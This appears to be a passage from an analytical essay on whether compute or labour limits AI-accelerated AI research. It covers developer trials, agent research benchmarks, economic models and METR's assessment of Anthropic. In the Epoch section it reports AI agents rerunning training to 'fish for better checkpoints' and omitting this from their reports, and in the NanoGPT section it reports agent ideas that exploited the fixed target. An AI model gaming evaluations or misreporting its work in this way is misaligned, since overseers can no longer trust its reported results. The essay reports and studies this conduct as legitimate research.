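The best-known reason to distrust such reports is a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers chose real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. According to a summary on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, the developers expected AI to cut their time on the 246 tasks by 24 per cent. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

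AI tools have improved so much since the trial that its measure of their help is now mainly of historical interest. The trial also tested a demanding case, experts working on large codebases they already knew well. Its evidence about self-reports remains more useful. METR's survey respondents recalled an uplift of 1.3 for March 2025, which is similar to what developers in the trial believed they were getting at the time, when AI was slowing them down.

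In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time with AI than without it (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less time (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

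METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Developers become less willing to work without AI as the tools improve, and more of them declined to take part this time for that reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants did not submit some tasks because they were unwilling to do them by hand. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Participants who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

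METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates the speedup without a comparison group. An AI judge read 5,305 transcripts from seven METR staff using Claude Code and estimated how long an engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The staff appeared to finish these tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the true speedup, which is probably much lower, because they cover only tasks that people gave to the agent.

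### What researchers expect to wait for

Researchers seem better able to say what holds up their work than to estimate how long it would have taken without AI, because they can see a queue for chips but have to imagine doing the same work without AI.

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about the kind of full automation that Davidson and Houlden simulate, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. Compute would go on growing at its usual rate, with enough extra to run the copies. As Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports, most of them expected the time needed to run experiments to become the main constraint. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips. They still guessed that progress would be considerably faster:

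| Researcher | Guess | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in under 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10 times at first, then about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3 times at first, then 5 to 10 |

The researchers' estimates varied about as widely as the economic models' results. For this much labour, those results range from about 5 times, with ρ at −0.4, to 30 times under Cobb–Douglas.

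Much of their disagreement was about how much compute better thinking could save. Researcher 1 thought that moving experiments to smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5 per cent, while researcher 3 expected a tenfold gain. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5 per cent to a factor of five. Several noted that coding time, not compute, usually limits small experiments. Faster coding should therefore allow many more small experiments, but it would help large ones less, because teams have usually found most of the bugs at a smaller scale.

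The sample was very small, with five people from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought believes it mainly represents researchers who expect fast progress. The five were also imagining agents that did not yet exist. Researchers have since had two more years of experience, but their answers about full automation would still be guesses.

In a two-hour exercise at METR described by Kwa (2026), three staff members did their current work while pretending to have agents that could handle tasks of about 200 human hours. Most guessed that they would get three to five times as much done as with the AI of February 2026. Based on the exercise, Kwa drew up a timeline for a typical future project, which lasts about six weeks but includes only around eight hours of work by agents. The rest is mostly waiting for test runs, human contractors, access to models and reviewers' comments.

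METR evaluates models rather than building them, so training runs would account for a larger share of the delays at an AI company. Researchers would also adapt to the delays. Tom Cunningham, one of the participants, suggested that agents could predict reviewers' comments or test results, so that researchers could revise their work before the actual review or test. Kwa expects researchers to start long experiments before knowing whether they will need them. That saves time but uses more compute, so it would help least at a company that is already short of chips.

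Some of the friction researchers describe has little to do with chips. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is transforming research and engineering, but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. A runaway loop would require AI to keep improving itself, each improvement to be larger than the last, and nothing to reduce efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three assumptions, and that adding more agents and compute to a problem produces more and more repetition.

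Lambert's first example is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error in predicting text, but lowering that error does not always make the model more useful to people. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging what the model already does well. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance.

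Lambert's argument relies more on experience of building models than on measurement, and Lambert still expected rapid progress for at least a year. It conflicts with Favaro and Clark's account, in which most progress is a long series of fixes that AI can make one at a time. If Lambert is right that the fixes interact, writing each one faster helps only until someone has to judge the whole model. More code or more chips would not overcome that limit until AI had much better research taste.

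## Tests in which AI agents do machine-learning research

Lambert's doubts about AI's research taste come from experience building models. Researchers can also test for taste directly by giving an agent a research problem, a supply of chips and several days, and comparing its results with people's. How the agent uses its budget helps to show what held it back. If it is still making steady progress when the budget runs out, it was short of compute. If it leaves much of the budget unused, or uses it on uninformative experiments, more chips would probably not have helped.

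### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Post-training is the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the trials and report a method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent paper that neither model had seen. The paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its own earlier mistakes.

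Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, the part of Sol's method that kept to the task achieved 15 per cent of the gain, apparently because Sol copied earlier techniques it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

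A shortage of chips does not explain these scores. Both models used some of their compute to repeat nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 said its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. An agent with promising ideas left could have used that compute to test them. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so people had to check everything the agents reported.

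A lack of ideas does not fully explain the results either, because three models that knew about SDPO still did not match the paper's score. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had evidently memorised the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly reconstructing the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas is still a bottleneck. Execution includes writing code that runs and, when a trial of a good idea fails, working out that the fault lies in the implementation or the settings.

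The comparison sets a high bar for the agents, because Epoch picked a method that had already worked. Many human projects with the same budget would have found nothing worth publishing, so achieving 15 per cent of SDPO's gain doesn't mean that Sol is 15 per cent as good as a typical researcher. The test also covered only one method. Owen and Bye think that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

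### Answering an open question

Epoch's agents had a score to improve, but in much of AI research nobody has defined one, and the researcher has to decide what evidence would answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this kind of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers in the role of conference reviewers.

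Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, further credit for chips, and open access to the web. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began well, proposing directions much like the authors' own. They then tested these ideas on small, hand-assembled or synthetic datasets and treated the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI systems. Those reviews raised many of the objections the authors later made, but the agents added caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments.

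Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although they could check the balance at any time and were encouraged to spend it. According to the trade magazine R&D World, one declared the project complete seven hours early, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, the agent spent the full $3,000 in just over two days and could do nothing with the remaining 100 or so hours. It did run out of compute, but it had planned badly, and nearly all the other failures recurred.

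The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would have avoided this bias, but it is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that reviewers accept. The low scores leave little doubt about these two papers, but they are a small sample.

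*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), which presents a benchmark in which agents go from an idea to a finished paper, also concludes that compute is not the bottleneck. These findings apply to the models of spring and summer 2026. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

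### Choosing better experiments

Epoch's agents used compute on trials from which they learnt nothing, and the agents in the shadow evaluations drew weak conclusions from badly designed trials. With better research taste, both groups could have learnt more from the same amount of compute.

Better judgement partly substitutes for chips because it raises how much a team learns from each trial. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure research taste in language models, calls taste a compute efficiency multiplier for this reason. In the CES formula from the section on economic models, better judgement would multiply the compute term, whereas ordinary extra labour would not. With equal weights and ρ at −0.4, unlimited labour on today's chips can make progress at most 5.7 times as fast. If an AI system chose experiments that were each worth twice as much, that limit would rise to about 11. A developer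 would gain this much only if the system chose that much better than the developer's current staff across all its research.

Better judgement can only partly replace compute, because someone still has to run the experiment. If only one of a team's ten trials matters, perfect judgement saves at most nine tenths of the compute. It saves much less when that trial is far larger than the others.

Research taste is hard to measure because researchers often disagree about which ideas are good. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research to measure how often a model prefers the same proposal as experienced researchers. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77 per cent of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60 per cent of the time at its highest effort, and guessing would give 50 per cent. TASTE measures agreement with experts and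 does not test how the chosen experiments turn out, so a model could score badly and still waste less compute than people do.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most tests give people a few hours or days at a task, but the NanoGPT speedrun has a public record of two years of human effort. Contestants try to train a small language model (124 million weights) to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. They can change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they set 82 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

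METR (2026) classified the first 77 speedrun records by how original each idea was and where it came from. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Adaptations of existing work sped it up by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the speedrun by a further factor of 1.6. Much of the early progress came from applying what researchers elsewhere already knew. The inventions include Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's weights that developers of much larger models have since adopted.

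Four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged that none of the four involved a deep idea. But they looked much like recent human records, and four cases are too few to show a difference. One agent noticed that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. METR could not tell how much people had guided the agents, how much compute the agents had used, or how many failed attempts preceded each success.

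METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon in July to measure what agents achieve alone. It is the budget at which an agent and people would make equal progress on a problem. Agents tend to be ahead on smaller budgets and people on larger ones, so a longer horizon means a more capable agent. Calculating it requires an estimate of what progress costs when people do the work. Two leading contributors recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8 per cent improvement. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for all the records and settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

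The cost of each 1 per cent cut in training time hardly changed as that time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the Jones model this would put β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, close to zero. METR doubts that the cost would stay this steady over a wider range. The contributors said that ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuitions had improved enough to compensate. The estimate also leaves out the effort behind published papers that contributors drew on.

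METR then ran six models for up to five days each, with a budget of up to $10,000 for models and chips together. All started from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent faster, gains comparable to one or two human contributions.

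These horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two models' ideas, but these accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the gain in speed. The best idea was GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data. Some of the other ideas exploited the exact target at which the run ends, for instance by freezing part of the network just before the model reached it. Most were small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer called "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought less useful for other models.

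One human contributor had spent about $3,000 on chips over 18 records, and the other had used a little over $3,000 of mostly sponsored compute for eight. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For the agents, experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. On these figures, agents needed perhaps ten times as much compute as people for each 1 per cent of improvement. METR attributes part of this gap to its own set-up, which gave each agent continuous access to 32 chips, and one contributor also had free use of another chip. Still, agents that make up for weaker ideas with more trials would be expensive to run at a company that is already short of chips.

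### What larger budgets and newer models add

Prime Intellect let two agents use its idle chips for two weeks (*Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun*, 2026). They worked on a version of the nanoGPT speedrun contest that counts training steps instead of seconds and allows changes mainly to the optimiser, schedules and starting values. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, against 2,990 for the best human method at the time. With enough compute, agents could therefore beat the human record, but only by 2 per cent.

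The human record later fell to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect has since measured how much of the gap between a baseline of 3,290 steps and that record various models can close:

| Model | Gap closed after one day | Gap closed by best result | Days to best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 |

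Fable 5 closed twice as much of the gap as Opus 4.8, so METR's horizons from July understate what newer models can do. The gains also slowed over time, with Fable 5 needing almost eight more days to match the progress of its first day.

### Why agents' gains flatten

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) explain why a developer can't get a hundred times the improvement by running an agent a hundred times, even if the agent can improve an algorithm more cheaply than a person can. They compare the two to a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. The robot is cheap and quick but can't reach the high branches, so once it has picked the low apples, running it for longer achieves nothing.

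In their model, the share of possible improvements that nobody has yet found is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. Both people and agents reduce the first term, but only people reduce the second. Suppose that agents can reach 30 per cent of the improvements and find them ten times as fast as people do for the same money. Taking r_A as 1 and r_H as 0.1, the shares found are:

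| Units of money spent | Found by agents alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 18% |
| 5 | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 30% | 63% |

People overtake the agents after about 3.4 units, which is the expenditure horizon in this example. A sensible developer would switch to people earlier, after about 1.35 units, when an extra dollar brings the same gain from either. By then the agents have found about three quarters of the gains they can reach. A new agent finds much less if agents of the same ability have already worked on the same algorithm.

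*Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a more general reason to expect this pattern. Agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. A developer could therefore get a lot of value from agents while spending little on them.

The model predicts that progress from autonomous agents comes in jumps. Each new generation can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, makes them quickly and then stalls. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could add the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work to well-optimised algorithms. They expect overall progress to be smoother than this, because companies release models often, people use AI in their own work, and human discoveries create new openings for agents. AI could keep improving itself in this way only if each increase in agents' abilities put enough new improvements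 within reach to produce an even larger increase in the next generation. That depends on how many fairly simple improvements remain, which nobody knows.

Once an agent has found everything it is able to find, more compute or more copies of it don't help, so its own ability is the binding constraint. Cunningham and Shetty leave the cost of experiments out of their model and acknowledge that compute may be a separate bottleneck.

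The evidence fits the model only loosely. Its equation implies a firm ceiling on gains, but METR found that newer AI models' gains kept growing with each doubling of spending into the thousands of dollars, and Fable 5 was still improving after a week. Agents may have no fixed limit and may instead keep finding harder improvements at a rapidly rising cost. More compute would then keep helping, but by less and less.

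Jumps of this kind might show up in the public record. In August 2026 Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Such series include discoveries that people make with AI's help, which tests of agents working alone miss, but the cause of a change is often unclear. The NanoGPT speedrun became about 14 times as fast in its first eight months and only 2.3 times as fast in the next 15, during which AI improved greatly. Progress probably slowed because contestants had used up the ideas they could import, but the dates alone could suggest that AI had slowed research down.

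### Saving compute with faster code

In some work, AI labour directly relieves a shortage of chips. Google's AlphaEvolve (2025) is a coding agent that proposes many versions of a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. According to Cunningham and Shetty, Google reported that AlphaEvolve sped up an important kernel (a low-level routine that runs on the chip) for training its Gemini models by 23 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing power.

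At Google's scale, 0.7 per cent is a large number of chips, and the saving lasts as long as the rule stays in use. But the saving is small compared with the industry's growth. A developer whose compute triples every year adds 0.7 per cent in a little over two days.

Savings like these are also limited. If a kernel takes up a tenth of training time, making it 23 per cent faster shortens training by about 2 per cent, and even an instantaneous kernel would save only 10 per cent. A better scheduling rule can at most put every idle chip to work. Agents can move on to other kernels, but every kernel has a physical limit on its speed. Faster code is therefore more likely to produce one of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe than a lasting acceleration.

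Kernels suit agents well because a program can time each version and check that its output is correct. One system, TTT-Discover, wrote a version of a kernel used in the protein-folding model AlphaFold that ran more than 15 per cent faster than the best human versions. The engineers who set the task thought its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but better executed.

### From small tests to frontier-scale research

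Some results from small models carry over to large ones. People developed Muon on the 124-million-weight model in the speedrun, and Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights. But a contest that uses small models will miss improvements that help only large models and reward some that help only small ones. The agents' adjustments to settings seem especially unlikely to transfer, because many of them suit only one model and one target.

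The agents' way of working may transfer even less well than their discoveries. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, which was practical because a training run took less than two minutes. If an informative trial for a frontier model needed 1 per cent of the compute of the final training run, testing 650 variants would take six and a half times as much compute as the final run. An agent that lacks ideas in the speedrun would therefore also lack compute if it searched for improvements to a frontier model in the same way.

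Agents left compute unused or wasted it in several of these tests, but this is weak evidence that compute would not limit automated research at a leading developer. The organisers chose problems with cheap trials, partly because they could not afford any others. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology by the team behind the shadow evaluations, argues that limits on compute, or the need for data from real-world experiments, could slow progress once agents have better judgement. It adds that some bottlenecks may not be visible yet because nothing has run into them.

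The results will also carry over better to some kinds of research than to others. METR expects improvements to post-training, to how finished models are run and to the tools around them to be fairly cheap to check, even at leading companies. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues note that this does not appear in the model's system card. Changes to pretraining are harder to check because a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on a run to find out whether one works.

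METR suggests that researchers could measure an agent's horizon in trials, meaning the number of times it tests a solution, instead of in dollars. Giving people and agents the same number of trials would show which of them learns more from each one. An agent that could match people's results with a dozen trials would be far more useful in pretraining research than one that needed hundreds, even if both had the same dollar horizon on NanoGPT.

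## Measured acceleration inside frontier developers

Outsiders can test agents only on problems whose trials need little compute, but a frontier developer's records cover full-size training runs and the work of its whole research staff. Some evidence of this kind about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came out in the last months of 2026. It shows how fast progress went while people, AI systems and chips were all increasing, so it is better evidence of whether progress has sped up than of which input was responsible.

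### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their work and findings. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. Anthropic had invited METR while preparing to sell shares to the public, and during the visit its chief executive called on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026).

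METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

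Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that the pace changed only once, with a step up at Claude Mythos.

The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative choices, and the bottom would mean almost no acceleration. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. METR suggests that the main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors.

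Anthropic's view was close to METR's but less firm. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a document in August saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of the document gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

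METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Other factors probably contributed to the first speed-up in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's training runs may well have kept growing, but unless that growth sped up, it can explain only the old pace, not the increase. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

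Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would be the most useful evidence on whether chips or labour limit Anthropic's research. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw it were unsure what it showed.

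Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

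### Other explanations of the trend

In a comment posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* about METR's findings, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may have had the same cause as OpenAI's a year earlier. The slope of the frontier's ECI trend roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's slope showed no break until late 2025, when it doubled too. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were too weak then. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused it, the same method arriving later at Anthropic could have caused Anthropic's acceleration.

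The argument has some force, because OpenAI's coding agents also improved, but the slope of its ECI trend did not double a second time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also supports the idea that a change of method can permanently alter the slope. On three of its four measures, reasoning models showed a one-time jump and also improved two to three times as fast as other models.

METR partly accepts this, since it thinks non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. Its 80 per cent figure refers to what keeps the pace high now. But then the line since the break would be roughly straight only because AI's contribution happened to grow about as fast as the earlier factor faded. METR may have evidence for this in the redacted material.

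The release of Mythos, a larger class of model, could also explain some of the acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, and thought this fitted the points quite well. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation, and the redrawn graph is consistent with that, but it lowers the lasting acceleration from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6.

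### Whether compute deserves part of the credit

METR excluded faster growth in training compute, but developers also use chips to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to use more chips for this as AI made its researchers more productive. He calls this R&D compute, which corresponds to experimental compute.

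He takes Greenblatt's Cobb–Douglas formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive. Each chip used for experiments becomes more valuable because there are more good ideas to test. If extra chips cost no more than before, the developer does best to expand experimental compute K-fold too. Software progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. When K is 2, labour contributes a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37, which are 55 and 45 per cent of the gain on a log scale.

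Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the result of applying this split to the 80 per cent that METR credits to AI. The last column shows what each share would mean if progress exactly doubled.

| Source of the acceleration | Share | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on research labour | 44% | 1.36 |
| Extra experimental compute | 36% | 1.28 |
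| Other causes | 20% | 1.15 |

On these figures, AI progress would have been only 1.36 times as fast if experimental compute had stayed on its previous trend. With the extra chips, the combined speedup was 1.74 times.

This calculation depends most on its assumption about price. A developer must buy extra chips or divert them from training runs and paying customers, and each additional chip may cost more than the last. If prices rose, the developer would expand its experiments less, and labour would account for more of the gain. The table shows the size of this effect when AI makes researchers four times as productive.

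| Rise in the price of the next chip with each doubling of experimental compute | Best expansion of experimental compute | AI's share of the joint gain | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 times | 55% | 44% |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 72% | 57% |
| 2 times | 1.6 times | 78% | 62% |
| 2.5 times | 1.5 times | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli concedes that a constant price is probably unrealistic, but points out that AI's share reaches 80 per cent only if the price rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling. That is correct for AI's share of the joint gain. But the headline result, that AI deserves less than half the credit, is much more sensitive to the price, because a rise of only 15 per cent per doubling brings AI's share of the whole acceleration up to half. A rise of that size seems quite likely, since Anthropic was paying a competitor for capacity in 2026, possibly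 at a premium.

Other assumptions lower AI's share of the gain. Barlark reports that if labour and compute are complements, the share stays below 75 per cent even when the price quadruples with each doubling. The labour exponent of 0.55 is also higher than developers' spending shares suggest. The upper figure from OpenAI's 2024 budget is 0.41. With that exponent and a constant price, AI would account for a third of the whole acceleration.

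Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its compute. For AI to account for 80 per cent of the joint gain, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that very hard to believe, because frontier developers think constantly about how to allocate compute. One researcher METR interviewed said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

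METR's published findings only partly answer the question. They rule out training compute as the cause and report no significant bottleneck in experimental compute over the next twelve months, but neither finding shows how fast experimental compute had been growing. Tadepalli interprets the second finding to mean that there may be no bottleneck because Anthropic can buy or reassign more chips. He also suggests that METR may have attributed the effects of those chips to AI, since AI made them worth having.

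That would be a reasonable way to count when explaining why progress sped up, because without AI neither the extra productivity nor the extra chips would have done much. It is wrong for estimating what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips, since part of the gain would then be unavailable. Tadepalli's case also rests on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on a measurement of what it did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now lists compute allocation among three regular disclosures. Those figures could help, provided they separate experiments from other uses and go back to before October 2025.

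Tom Davidson changed his interpretation over the same point. In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), posted on 12 November, he wrote that the result ruled out strong bottleneck views, because labour had accelerated and compute had not. In a revision six days later, he wrote that the result counted only against the most extreme view, on which extra labour barely helps unless compute speeds up too. He also specified that growth in training compute had not sped up, and left open whether growth in experimental compute had. The view that chips cap progress at several times today's pace remains untested, and he still finds such a limit very plausible.

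### If the acceleration compounds

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, drew a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026). Cotra argues that if overall progress has doubled, AI must have sped up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Effective compute grows partly through larger training runs, which have not accelerated, so software progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two, perhaps 2.5 to 3. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of that speedup.

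Researchers also need compute for experiments. Under a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights and no extra growth in compute, the increase in labour must be the square of the increase in software progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for today is therefore a tenfold uplift in labour. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, although such reports have tended to be too high.

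If AI's help keeps growing with its capability, the acceleration could compound, and Cotra says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. To see how compounding could produce such a short timeline, suppose the pace of research doubles each time it advances as far as it used to in two years. Starting from twice the old pace, the next doubling takes about nine months, the one after that four, and the one after that two. Even an infinite series of these doublings would take less than a year and a half in total.

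The labour needed for each step depends on what happens to compute. The table shows how much labour must increase to speed up software progress by a given amount, with labour and compute equally weighted at the start.

| Speed-up of software progress | Compute expands in step with labour | Cobb–Douglas, no extra compute | ρ = −0.4, no extra compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 4 | 5.2 |
| 3 times | 3 | 9 | 22 |
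| 4 times | 4 | 16 | 117 |
| 5 times | 5 | 25 | about 1,700 |

At a twofold speed-up, the two cases without extra compute are almost impossible to tell apart, because no one can measure uplift precisely enough to distinguish 4 from 5.2. At a fivefold speed-up, they differ by a factor of about 70. The acceleration at Anthropic therefore fits both Cotra's extrapolation and a limit that would soon stop the acceleration. If Anthropic did expand its experiments, as Tadepalli argues, the same doubling needed much less labour, and METR's figure no longer implies the tenfold uplift. The next doubling would then need another large increase in chips.

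Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration provides another check. The trend line in METR's graph rises by about 29 AECI points a year, according to dprkay. If those points are about as large as ECI points, and the return to research is 1, research effort would have had to grow nearly 90-fold over the year to meet the condition. If all of Cotra's tenfold uplift arose in that year, and effort grew as much as labour did, the product that has to exceed 1 would be only about 0.5. Counting labour as half of research effort lowers it to about 0.26.

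A loop with a product of 0.5 would still eventually double the pace of progress. Each gain from more staff and chips makes AI better at research, which adds further progress half as large as the original gain. The next rounds add a quarter, then an eighth, and the total approaches twice the original gain. Progress settling at this faster pace would fit a trend line that is roughly straight on either side of the break. But the pace would still depend on growth in staff and chips, and if they stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

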